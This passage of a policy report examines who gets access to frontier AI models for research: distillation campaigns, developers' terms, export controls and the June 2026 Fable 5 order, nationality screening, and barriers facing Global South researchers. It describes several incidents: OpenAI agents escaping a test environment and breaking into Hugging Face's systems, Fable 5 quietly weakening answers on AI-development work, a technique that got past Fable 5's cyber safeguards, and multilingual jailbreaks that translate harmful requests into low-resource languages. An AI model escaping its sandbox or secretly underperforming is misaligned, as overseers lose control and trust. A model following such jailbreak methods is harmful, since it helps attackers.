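| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax was collecting the exchanges for training. These claims all come from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it names.

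Distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the safeguards on the original model don't carry over to the copy. But asking applicants about competitors would not have stopped these campaigns, because the labs mostly used networks of fake accounts or bought transcripts from people who already had access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Vetting may have kept the labs out, or they may have preferred easier targets. Zhipu, for example, tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, then gave up and switched to models whose safeguards its employees considered weaker.

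Safety research usually needs far fewer answers than these campaigns collected. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used at most 3,000 queries per model to train a detector for lies told by language models. Alibaba's campaign was about 50,000 times as large. A cap on queries could allow many studies while slowing large-scale copying. It wouldn't prevent copying altogether, since Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these labs collected.

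### What the developers' terms forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, but they draw the line in different places.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid business customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service". As of May 2026, the clause gave training competing AI models as one example and also forbade customers to help anyone else do these things, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) go further and mention training "any" AI model. A student who trains a small spam filter on answers from a personal Claude account might break that rule, depending on whether it is read as covering every model or only competing ones.

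OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 forbid using a model's output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". They exempt customizing OpenAI's models through its tools, and developing models that mainly classify or organize data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell those models. ConductAtlas (2026) lists a similar ban in the European consumer terms that OpenAI updated in May 2026.

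Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services" or attempting to extract or replicate the underlying models.

Anthropic's rule is the broadest because it covers every competing product, while OpenAI's and Google's cover competing models. The three clauses don't forbid testing a model, but they have no exception for safety research. A rival that finds a weakness in Claude will probably check its own model for the same weakness and fix it, which makes it hard to say whether the rival was testing Claude or using it to improve a competing product.

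### Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025

That ambiguity led to a public dispute shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes WIRED's report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

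OpenAI's spokesperson, however, said that it used Claude for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements, according to Crouse (2025) in *Claude API Controversy*. The spokesperson also called Anthropic's decision to block access disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models, including on safety-related prompts.

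Both accounts can be true. Checking how Claude answers a question about self-harm is safety testing, while using Claude Code to write software for GPT-5 would be building a competing product. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, in effect replacing general access with access for those purposes only. Later that month, the two companies published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's models.

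Anthropic went too far in the other direction in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on using it to develop other AI models. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reported that Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limits visible after researchers objected. Hidden limits are worse for researchers than an open refusal because someone measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do.

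### Independence from commercial interests

Funding can influence findings even when no one commits fraud. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favorable conclusions more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. A researcher who hopes for another grant from an AI developer may choose less demanding tests or wait longer to publish unfavorable results.

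The EU's Digital Services Act requires vetted researchers to be independent from commercial interests. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, advises applicants that being transparent about such interests "would not suffice". A professor who is a paid consultant to a platform therefore can't meet this requirement by declaring the fee. The requirement also covers researchers who want only publicly accessible data.

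The guidance on past ties is less clear. The regulator's guide addresses whether earlier funding from a platform is a problem only by restating the test, and it sets no waiting period after a grant or job ends. A researcher whose platform grant ended three years ago can't tell from the guide whether to apply.

Applicants must separately disclose who funds the proposed research. That would reveal a platform's grant for the study, but not necessarily an applicant's shares in the platform or consulting fee for unrelated work, so the regulator also needs the independence test. The rules set no procedure for changing the names on an application while the regulator is assessing it, so a team that discovers a member's conflict at that stage may have to start again.

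Disclosure works best if it comes early. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch revealed at the same time that OpenAI had funded the set. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch later acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

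### Evaluators whom developers pay

Some companies test models for a fee, often paid by the developer whose model they are testing. These evaluators have a reason to be careful, since their reputation depends on finding real faults, but they also have a reason to keep the developer happy.

Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off in which evaluators who work inside a company see more than outside auditors but are less independent. They give an example of how much a developer can control even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

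The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent external evaluators. It makes exceptions, such as when a developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The Code also requires developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues explain that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't define what each involves. They suggest that the three standards correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December 2026, so it placed no duties on evaluators or developers.

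An experiment with pollution auditors suggests how to make paid evaluators more honest. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) had some auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the payment mattered. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, though random assignment would be harder because few evaluators have the necessary skills.

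### Three hard cases

Refusing everyone with ties to a competitor would help a developer avoid many of these problems, but it would also exclude most of the people who build frontier models, who are among those who best understand how the models fail. Narrower rules can require applicants to disclose their ties, step aside from decisions their ties might affect (recusal), or use the access only for a stated purpose.

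Suppose a professor who works at Google one day a week asks Anthropic for access to Claude's internals. She can disclose the job, her pay and any shares she owns. A colleague with no such ties can handle any comparison between Claude and Google's Gemini. Anthropic can also limit her to one study on a university account. But she will still know what she learned about Claude when she works at Google. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements and giving evaluators only the information their role requires, and both would help here.

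Anthropic could also offer a researcher with a conflict of interest more queries instead of access to the model's internals. Whether that is a fair substitute depends on the study. Goyal and colleagues trained small models to carry out simulated audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treats two groups equally, but deeper access was decisive in catching a developer reporting false answers. Both tests used small classifiers, so the results may not hold for a model like Claude. If they do, a researcher with a conflict could do useful fairness work through queries alone, while auditors who check a developer's honesty would need both deep access and strong independence.

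A safety start-up may become a competitor without intending to. Suppose one uses outputs from OpenAI's models to train a tool that detects when AI agents cheat. OpenAI's exemption for classifiers covers the tool while the start-up keeps it in-house, but not once the start-up sells it or gives it away. The start-up would then have to argue that its tool doesn't compete with anything OpenAI offers, which becomes harder as OpenAI adds products. A narrower clause could forbid training only general-purpose models, which would allow safety tools. OpenAI would lose some protection for its own safety products, but other companies could use the start-up's tool.

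A developer's employee who tests a competitor's model has the clearest conflict of interest and perhaps the most to contribute. Google's engineers, for example, know where models tend to break, have the computing power to test Claude thoroughly and would be pleased to find a flaw, though they might exaggerate it. Exaggeration matters less if they publish their prompts and methods, because Anthropic and others can then repeat the test. To protect Claude, Anthropic could admit only staff who don't train Google's models, forbid them from passing on Claude's outputs for training and check their usage logs.

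A limited-purpose rule can still be too restrictive. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use some unreleased products only for evaluation and testing, and forbid them to disclose the outputs to third parties without Google's written permission. A researcher could find a serious fault and be unable to publish the output that proves it. A better rule would let researchers publish the evidence once the developer has had a reasonable time to fix the fault.

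## Nationality restrictions and export controls

Export controls limit what people may send out of a country, mainly to keep weapons and dual-use goods away from rivals. US controls also limit what people may share with foreign colleagues inside the country, so they can exclude a researcher who has passed every other check. AI developers add their own rules about where users are and who owns the users' companies.

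### What US export law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the controls apply to commodities, software and technology. Technology here means information, such as a blueprint, needed to develop, produce or use something. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its user and its intended use.

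Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in Ohio who shows a controlled chip design to a colleague from India needs a license if sending the design to India would require one. The rule no longer applies if the colleague gets a green card. Someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

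Most university scientists can ignore this rule because of an exemption for fundamental research, which follows a policy that President Reagan set in 1985. The regulations don't apply to technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics, as long as the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. A foreign doctoral student can therefore work on an unpublished algorithm without a license. A company that sponsors the work may check a draft for its own confidential information, but if it can veto the paper, the university may lose the exemption. The confidentiality terms that developers attach to early access can thus delay publication and also cause legal trouble.

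The exemption covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. A controlled design that a company lends to a laboratory stays controlled, even if the laboratory publishes all its results. If the government controlled an AI model in the same way, a foreign student might be allowed to discuss a study of the model but not to run the experiments.

### How the rules fit a model on a server

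Congress and BIS wrote these rules for goods and files, and most people who use an AI model receive neither. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and access to it. The weights, the numbers that make up the model, fit the law best because someone could copy them and run the model elsewhere. But they stay on the developer's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. An output might count as technology if it contained information needed to build or use a controlled item. Access to the running model is the hardest of the three to call an export.

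BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

The government could reply that distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is reasonable, though distilling a model may be much easier to automate than reconstructing a program.

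Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The House passed the act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A companion bill was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July. Read literally, the act could cover a Korean postdoc in Boston who uses a server in Virginia. Its sponsors are mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent AI chips abroad, and BIS would still have to decide which items and countries to cover.

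In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed export controls directly on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and required a license for every destination, with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

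BIS formally removed the control on weights on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The new rule restricts remote access to chips by regulating chip sales. An exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This test concerns companies, so it doesn't affect a Chinese student at an American university.

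### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong cyber safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company privately that it needs a license, with immediate effect. This one required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time,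 it turned off both models for everyone. The shutdown also affected the National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos, as Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported.

Security researchers protested that weekend in an open letter led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). More than 80 executives and experts had signed the letter by the time Dawn published *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

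On June 15, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a federal court to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

Lutnick partly relented on June 26. His second letter let about 100 approved organizations use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained under the order.

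On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists the commitments that Lutnick cited. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on releases of current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

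### Why the government acted, and why Anthropic objected

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness".

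Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. It said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also argued that recalling every model with such a weakness would stop almost all new releases. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. These are a company's tests of its own product, but other researchers can repeat the ones that used publicly available models.

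Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This helped end the dispute, but the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The order was badly matched to the problem. A technique that gets past safeguards works equally well for Americans and foreigners, and a foreign intelligence service can use an American's account. If the weakness was as serious as Sacks said, the government had a reason to take Fable 5 offline for everyone until Anthropic fixed it. The nationality rule took the model offline for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. The rule also covered British staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, because they counted as foreign persons just as Russian officers did.

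The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries to justify a rule covering foreigners from every country. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order followed the government's own risk evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

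In its letter of June 26, the government largely based access on whether a user's organization was approved, rather than on the user's nationality. A French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, while an American at an unapproved company could not. This let the government judge how an organization would control the model, but it also left researchers dependent on a list that Lutnick could change at any time.

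### Developers' rules on location and ownership

Developers had restricted access by country long before the order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish lists of the countries where they offer their services, and China and Russia are not on them. The lists apply to users' location, whatever their citizenship, so a Chinese citizen can use Claude in Boston. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported places in July 2024. Developers can check internet addresses, phone numbers and payment details, but users can disguise their location with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country.

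In September 2025, Anthropic began barring any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. Anthropic argued that the Chinese government could legally compel such companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, and that Chinese companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to get access.

The different rules produce different results for the same applicants:

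| Rule | Chinese citizen on a student visa in Boston | US citizen living in Shanghai | Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | License needed | License needed if remote use counts as an export | License needed |
| Supported-country list | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Allowed | Depends on the employer | Not allowed |

The ownership rule targets the risk more precisely than a list of countries, because a parent company can give orders to its subsidiary. It also restricts individuals less, since a Chinese scientist can satisfy it by working for a different employer. But a 50% threshold doesn't cover companies in which a Chinese investor holds 49% and has great influence. Ownership can also be hard to trace, and a company that uses fake accounts, as in the distillation campaigns, never has to disclose its owners.

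### The argument for screening by nationality

The main argument for considering nationality is that a government can direct people who have no wish to cause harm. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a researcher with parents in China may find it hard to refuse a request from the security services. Application forms, proposal review and track records don't help much with this, because a researcher may be sincere and highly qualified when applying but come under pressure two years later.

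Theft by insiders does happen. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about its AI infrastructure while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A ban on Chinese employees would have prevented the theft, but it would also have excluded all of Google's other Chinese engineers.

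Restricting access by nationality would exclude many leading AI researchers at US institutions. In 2022, 38% of them had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and many of those who studied in China have since become US citizens.

Suppose 10,000 researchers apply to a program, 2,000 of them are Chinese citizens, and 4 of those 2,000 would pass what they learn to an intelligence service. Rejecting all 2,000 would prevent 4 wrongful admissions and wrongly exclude 1,996 people, or 499 for each wrongful admission prevented. Also rejecting 3,000 applicants from other countries, one of whom was a spy, would prevent one more wrongful admission and wrongly exclude another 2,999 people. Such a ban might be justified for a handful of people handling model weights, but hardly for a program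 that lets researchers send queries.

### Effects on laboratories, and the trouble with enforcement

Research groups often include people from several countries. If only some members may use a model, the professor has to give them separate accounts, keep controlled material off shared computers and watch what people say in meetings. Students who can't use the group's main tool may have to change projects. Laboratories in allied countries would lose access unless they got a license. AI companies would also have to exclude some of their own staff. Rozenshtein warns that controlling weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worry the government, and would eventually make it hard to recruit foreign talent.

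Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check their AI users' nationality. Developers' existing identity checks would often not be enough. A US driver's license doesn't show its holder's citizenship, and someone with two passports can choose which to present. Asking hundreds of millions of users for a passport and proof of immigration status would be expensive and would create another collection of documents that could be stolen.

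Employers also have to avoid illegal discrimination when they comply with export controls. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the US Justice Department found that the company's export-compliance checks had discriminated against workers who weren't citizens.

A nationality check is easiest to enforce against people who tell the truth. A foreign student will show a real passport and lose access, while an intelligence officer may use a stolen American identity, as did the North Korean operative whom KnowBe4 hired. The check is therefore less effective against professional spies, though it still makes their work harder and may stop amateurs.

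### The China Initiative

The United States has looked for spies among scientists with ties to China. The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. The department never published a full list of cases, so *MIT Technology Review* compiled one in 2021. It found 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Many of the cases against academics concerned a failure to disclose Chinese jobs or grants.

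Several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, after a jury had failed to agree. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. Both were born in China, but Hu was a Canadian citizen and Chen an American. A citizenship check would have missed Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard whose conviction was one of the best known. He had lied about his ties to a Chinese university and the payments he received from it.

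The government did catch spies in these years. In 2021, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology. Investigators had evidence of his actions, including approaches to an engineer at GE Aviation, so they didn't need to suspect every Chinese engineer in the industry.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said that a review had found no sign of racial bias in the prosecutors' decisions but that the program had created a harmful perception of bias. In a survey of 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) found that 72% didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, but the team also estimated from publication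 records that 75% more scientists of Chinese descent left after the initiative began, about two-thirds of them for China. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities probably contributed to the increase.

Refusing someone access to a model is much milder than prosecuting them, so AI developers need not expect effects on this scale. The initiative may also have deterred an unknown number of thefts. Even so, the departures suggest that broad suspicion can send skilled researchers to the country the policy was meant to hold back.

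### Narrower checks

Canada applies a more specific test to public grants for research on sensitive technologies. Since 2024, it has refused to fund projects if any researcher working on them is currently affiliated with, or receives support from, one of about 100 listed institutions linked to foreign military or security bodies. Most are in China, and the rest are in Iran and Russia. Eligibility depends on these ties rather than citizenship, so the rule excludes a Canadian with a paid post at a listed university but not a Chinese citizen without such ties. The test will miss people who hide their ties, and it may unfairly exclude a researcher for harmless work at a large university that also has a military laboratory.

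Britain uses nationality to decide whom to examine more closely. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign students and researchers need a certificate before they can work on certain sensitive subjects. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allied countries are exempt. Officials look at each applicant's background and proposed research, so a Chinese or Indian applicant has to wait but may well be approved. The exemptions mean that an Indian with no dubious contacts faces more scrutiny under the scheme than an American who has them.

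For their most dangerous models, AI developers could ask all applicants about current posts, funding and obligations to foreign governments, and send the difficult cases to specialists. The US government already helps review applications for Anthropic's highest cyber tier, so it could contribute intelligence that a company doesn't have. Specialists would make mistakes too, but applicants could respond to a specific concern, such as an undisclosed grant, which they can't do if they are refused only because of their nationality.

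## Barriers for researchers in the Global South

Nationality rules explicitly exclude some researchers in the Global South, meaning the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. More often, these researchers face requirements that apply to everyone but are harder to meet where they live.

A hypothetical lecturer at a public university in Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, studies theft from mobile-money accounts, which many Congolese use to pay and get paid by phone. She wants a model with relaxed safeguards to help her analyze the malicious apps that thieves use. She is well qualified, and most of her papers are in French.

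### Getting onto the list

Until September 2026, the lecturer couldn't have applied to Anthropic, because it didn't offer Claude in her country. As of April, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omitted 21 of the 193 UN members. Nine of them were African: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. OpenAI's country list for its API omitted eight members in June, none of them African. Both companies have to follow US sanctions law, so the law alone can't explain why 13 countries on OpenAI's list were missing from Anthropic's.

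Claude's geographic coverage has grown quickly. Its first expansion, in 2023, reached 95 countries, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries*. These included Zambia and Sierra Leone but not Canada, so the gaps haven't always followed wealth. Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026) reported that Ethiopia had gained access by May 2026.

*The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how people in the Congo used Claude before it became available there. They disguised their location with a virtual private network and paid with foreign bank cards or through friends abroad. This broke Anthropic's terms, so they could lose their accounts and everything in them, and a start-up couldn't safely build a product on Claude. Mbaya inferred these risks from the terms and invited users to send in their own experiences.

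The Congolese digital ministry announced in September that Claude was available, after officials had contacted Anthropic. A local organization, CENSWEB, had also campaigned for it. Neither the ministry nor Anthropic explained what had changed. Mbaya objects less to the exclusion than to the missing criteria, since a government that doesn't know why its country is off the list can't fix the problem.

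Being on the general list doesn't guarantee access to a verification program. OpenAI doesn't name the regions where Daybreak is unavailable, so nobody outside the company can count them. The lecturer also has to finish the account-security steps before she can start the identity check, so she might buy a security key before learning that OpenAI can't verify her.

Some research credit programs exclude countries by name. Anthropic bars legal residents of nine countries, including Myanmar, Sudan and Syria, from its AI for Science program. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program Application* invites early-stage researchers from every country its API supports, including Sudan and Myanmar. A scientist at the University of Khartoum can therefore apply to OpenAI for credits, but not to Anthropic unless she is a legal resident of a country that isn't barred, such as Egypt.

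### Documents, cards and keys

Researchers in supported countries still have to prove who they are. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an original, physical ID from a supported country, while Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* accepts physical IDs from "most countries". Both reject digital IDs and temporary paper ones. The Democratic Republic of the Congo went decades without issuing an ordinary national identity card, and many people there use a voter card instead. A passport is probably more likely to be accepted, but it costs money and takes time to get. Nigeria's national register has mostly given people a number and a printed slip rather than a plastic card. Governments choose paper and digital IDs partly because they are cheap.

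Identity checks can also fail when a researcher's ID and account show their name in different scripts. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the verification page locked because the Chinese name on a Taiwanese ID didn't match the English name on the account. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, users in Saudi Arabia and South Korea describe repeated failures, although OpenAI supports both countries. These are unverified complaints from fairly rich places, and they don't show how often checks fail. But researchers with an Ethiopian ID in Amharic or a Bangladeshi ID in Bengali could plausibly have the same name mismatch.

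Payment requirements can exclude researchers who have a mobile-money account but no card that works abroad. Anthropic doesn't offer its cyber program on the free plan, and OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a paid plan. Anthropic also checks a card's billing address and country of origin against a list of supported locations. Even its free seats for scientists require a valid payment method.

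Daybreak requires her to have a physical security key, which costs about $30 and may have to come from another country. OpenAI currently refuses some keys, for example two TrustKey models, so someone who buys the wrong one has to buy another.

If the lecturer applied through her university, she would avoid the individual key requirement but face other paperwork. Both developers may ask for a registration number, and a public university created by government decree may not appear in the company register. For Anthropic's Red Team Access, the university would also have to meet the requirements for in-house teams, including a security certificate or similar proof. Conference talks count as evidence of a team's work, but researchers from poor countries often have trouble getting to conferences. In 2019, Canada initially refused visas to 15 of the 44 people who planned to attend the Black in AI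 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference held that year in Vancouver. Anthropic doesn't require evidence in English, but a reviewer who can't read French would find her work harder to assess.

Developers can adapt their checks. Phone verification normally relies on text messages, but OpenAI also sends codes by WhatsApp in 12 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan (OpenAI, *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?*).

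### The cost in research salaries

The same price takes a much larger share of some researchers' pay than of others'. India's standard government fellowship pays new doctoral students 37,000 rupees (roughly $400) a month, while the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship pays about $3,080 a month ($37,000 a year).

| Item | Approximate price | Share of the Indian monthly stipend | Share of the US monthly stipend |
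|---|---|---|---|
| Basic paid plan, per month | $20 | 5% | 0.6% |
| Hardware security key | $30 | 8% | 1% |
| Course and exam for OSCP, an offensive security certificate | $1,700 | 425% | 55% |

These are list prices set against stipends. They show how heavy the burden is, but not how many people it stops from applying.

Research through an API can cost more in some languages than in others. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and their software often splits text in less common languages into more tokens. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues (2023) found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, though newer models have narrowed the gap. According to Flowith (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At that price, a study with 3,000 queries, each using 1,000 tokens of input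 and 500 of output, would cost $52.50. In a language that needs three times as many tokens, it would cost $157.50, or about 40% of the Indian student's monthly stipend.

### Who has access now

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of verified users or research credits by country. Anthropic reports that AI for Science has backed "hundreds of projects", but that total doesn't show where the recipients work.

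Ordinary use is better documented. Anthropic's Economic Index reported in September 2025 that India's share of Claude use was 0.27 times its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was 0.2 for Nigeria and about 4.6 for Singapore. Cost and payment problems probably contribute to the difference, as do slow internet connections and the number of people in office jobs.

Studies of AI's effects on people have a similar imbalance. Ali Akbar Septiandri and colleagues (2023) examined papers from FAccT, a leading conference on AI fairness, and found that 84% of those studying people used only participants from Western countries. A 2025 review of nearly 300 papers on language model safety, led by Zheng-Xin Yong, found that even widely spoken languages other than English got little attention.

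### What safety research misses

Safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. In 2023, Yong and two colleagues at Brown University used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% when an attacker could try several of the less common languages.

That team worked in Rhode Island with a free translation tool, so finding this kind of weakness doesn't always require local researchers. But evaluators also need to know which insults have started violence and which stereotypes keep people from getting or holding jobs, and they can't learn that from a translation tool. A test written around American ideas of race would not cover caste, for example. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked GPT-5 to complete 105 sentences about caste from a dataset designed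 for India, and the model chose the stereotype in 80 of them.

In Latin America, a group led by researchers in Argentina worked with 370 high-school teachers and their students to write more than 46,000 sentences for testing models' biases. Current models failed to recognize more stereotypes in the resulting dataset, HESEIA (2025), than in earlier ones. For AfriHate (2025), native speakers labeled hate speech in 15 African languages. Moderators who search for keywords in these languages can easily mistake an ordinary phrase for abuse or miss a coded threat. Most of this work needed only public models or none at all, so a lack of local knowledge and of money to pay people for it matters at least as much as a lack of privileged access.

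A country can suffer from a model's misuse while its own researchers have no lawful way to test the model. Bella (2026), in *L’IA Claude d’Anthropic détournée pour des opérations d’influence dans cinq pays africains*, reports that Anthropic's September review of misuse named the Congo, the Central African Republic, Kenya, Sudan and a fifth African country. According to PressAfrik's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, people had used Claude to speed up propaganda campaigns and design mass-surveillance platforms. Three of the five countries were not on Anthropic's April list of supported countries. The operators may have worked from elsewhere, so this doesn't prove that they got around the regional block.

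### Why developers limit regions

Anthropic gives its reasons only in general terms. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks", but most of the detail concerns its ownership rule for companies controlled from places such as China, which explains little about Mali or Ethiopia. Mbaya lists other possible reasons, including payment systems, tax registration, data-protection law and the ability to moderate content in local languages, but has no evidence that any of them applied to the Congo.

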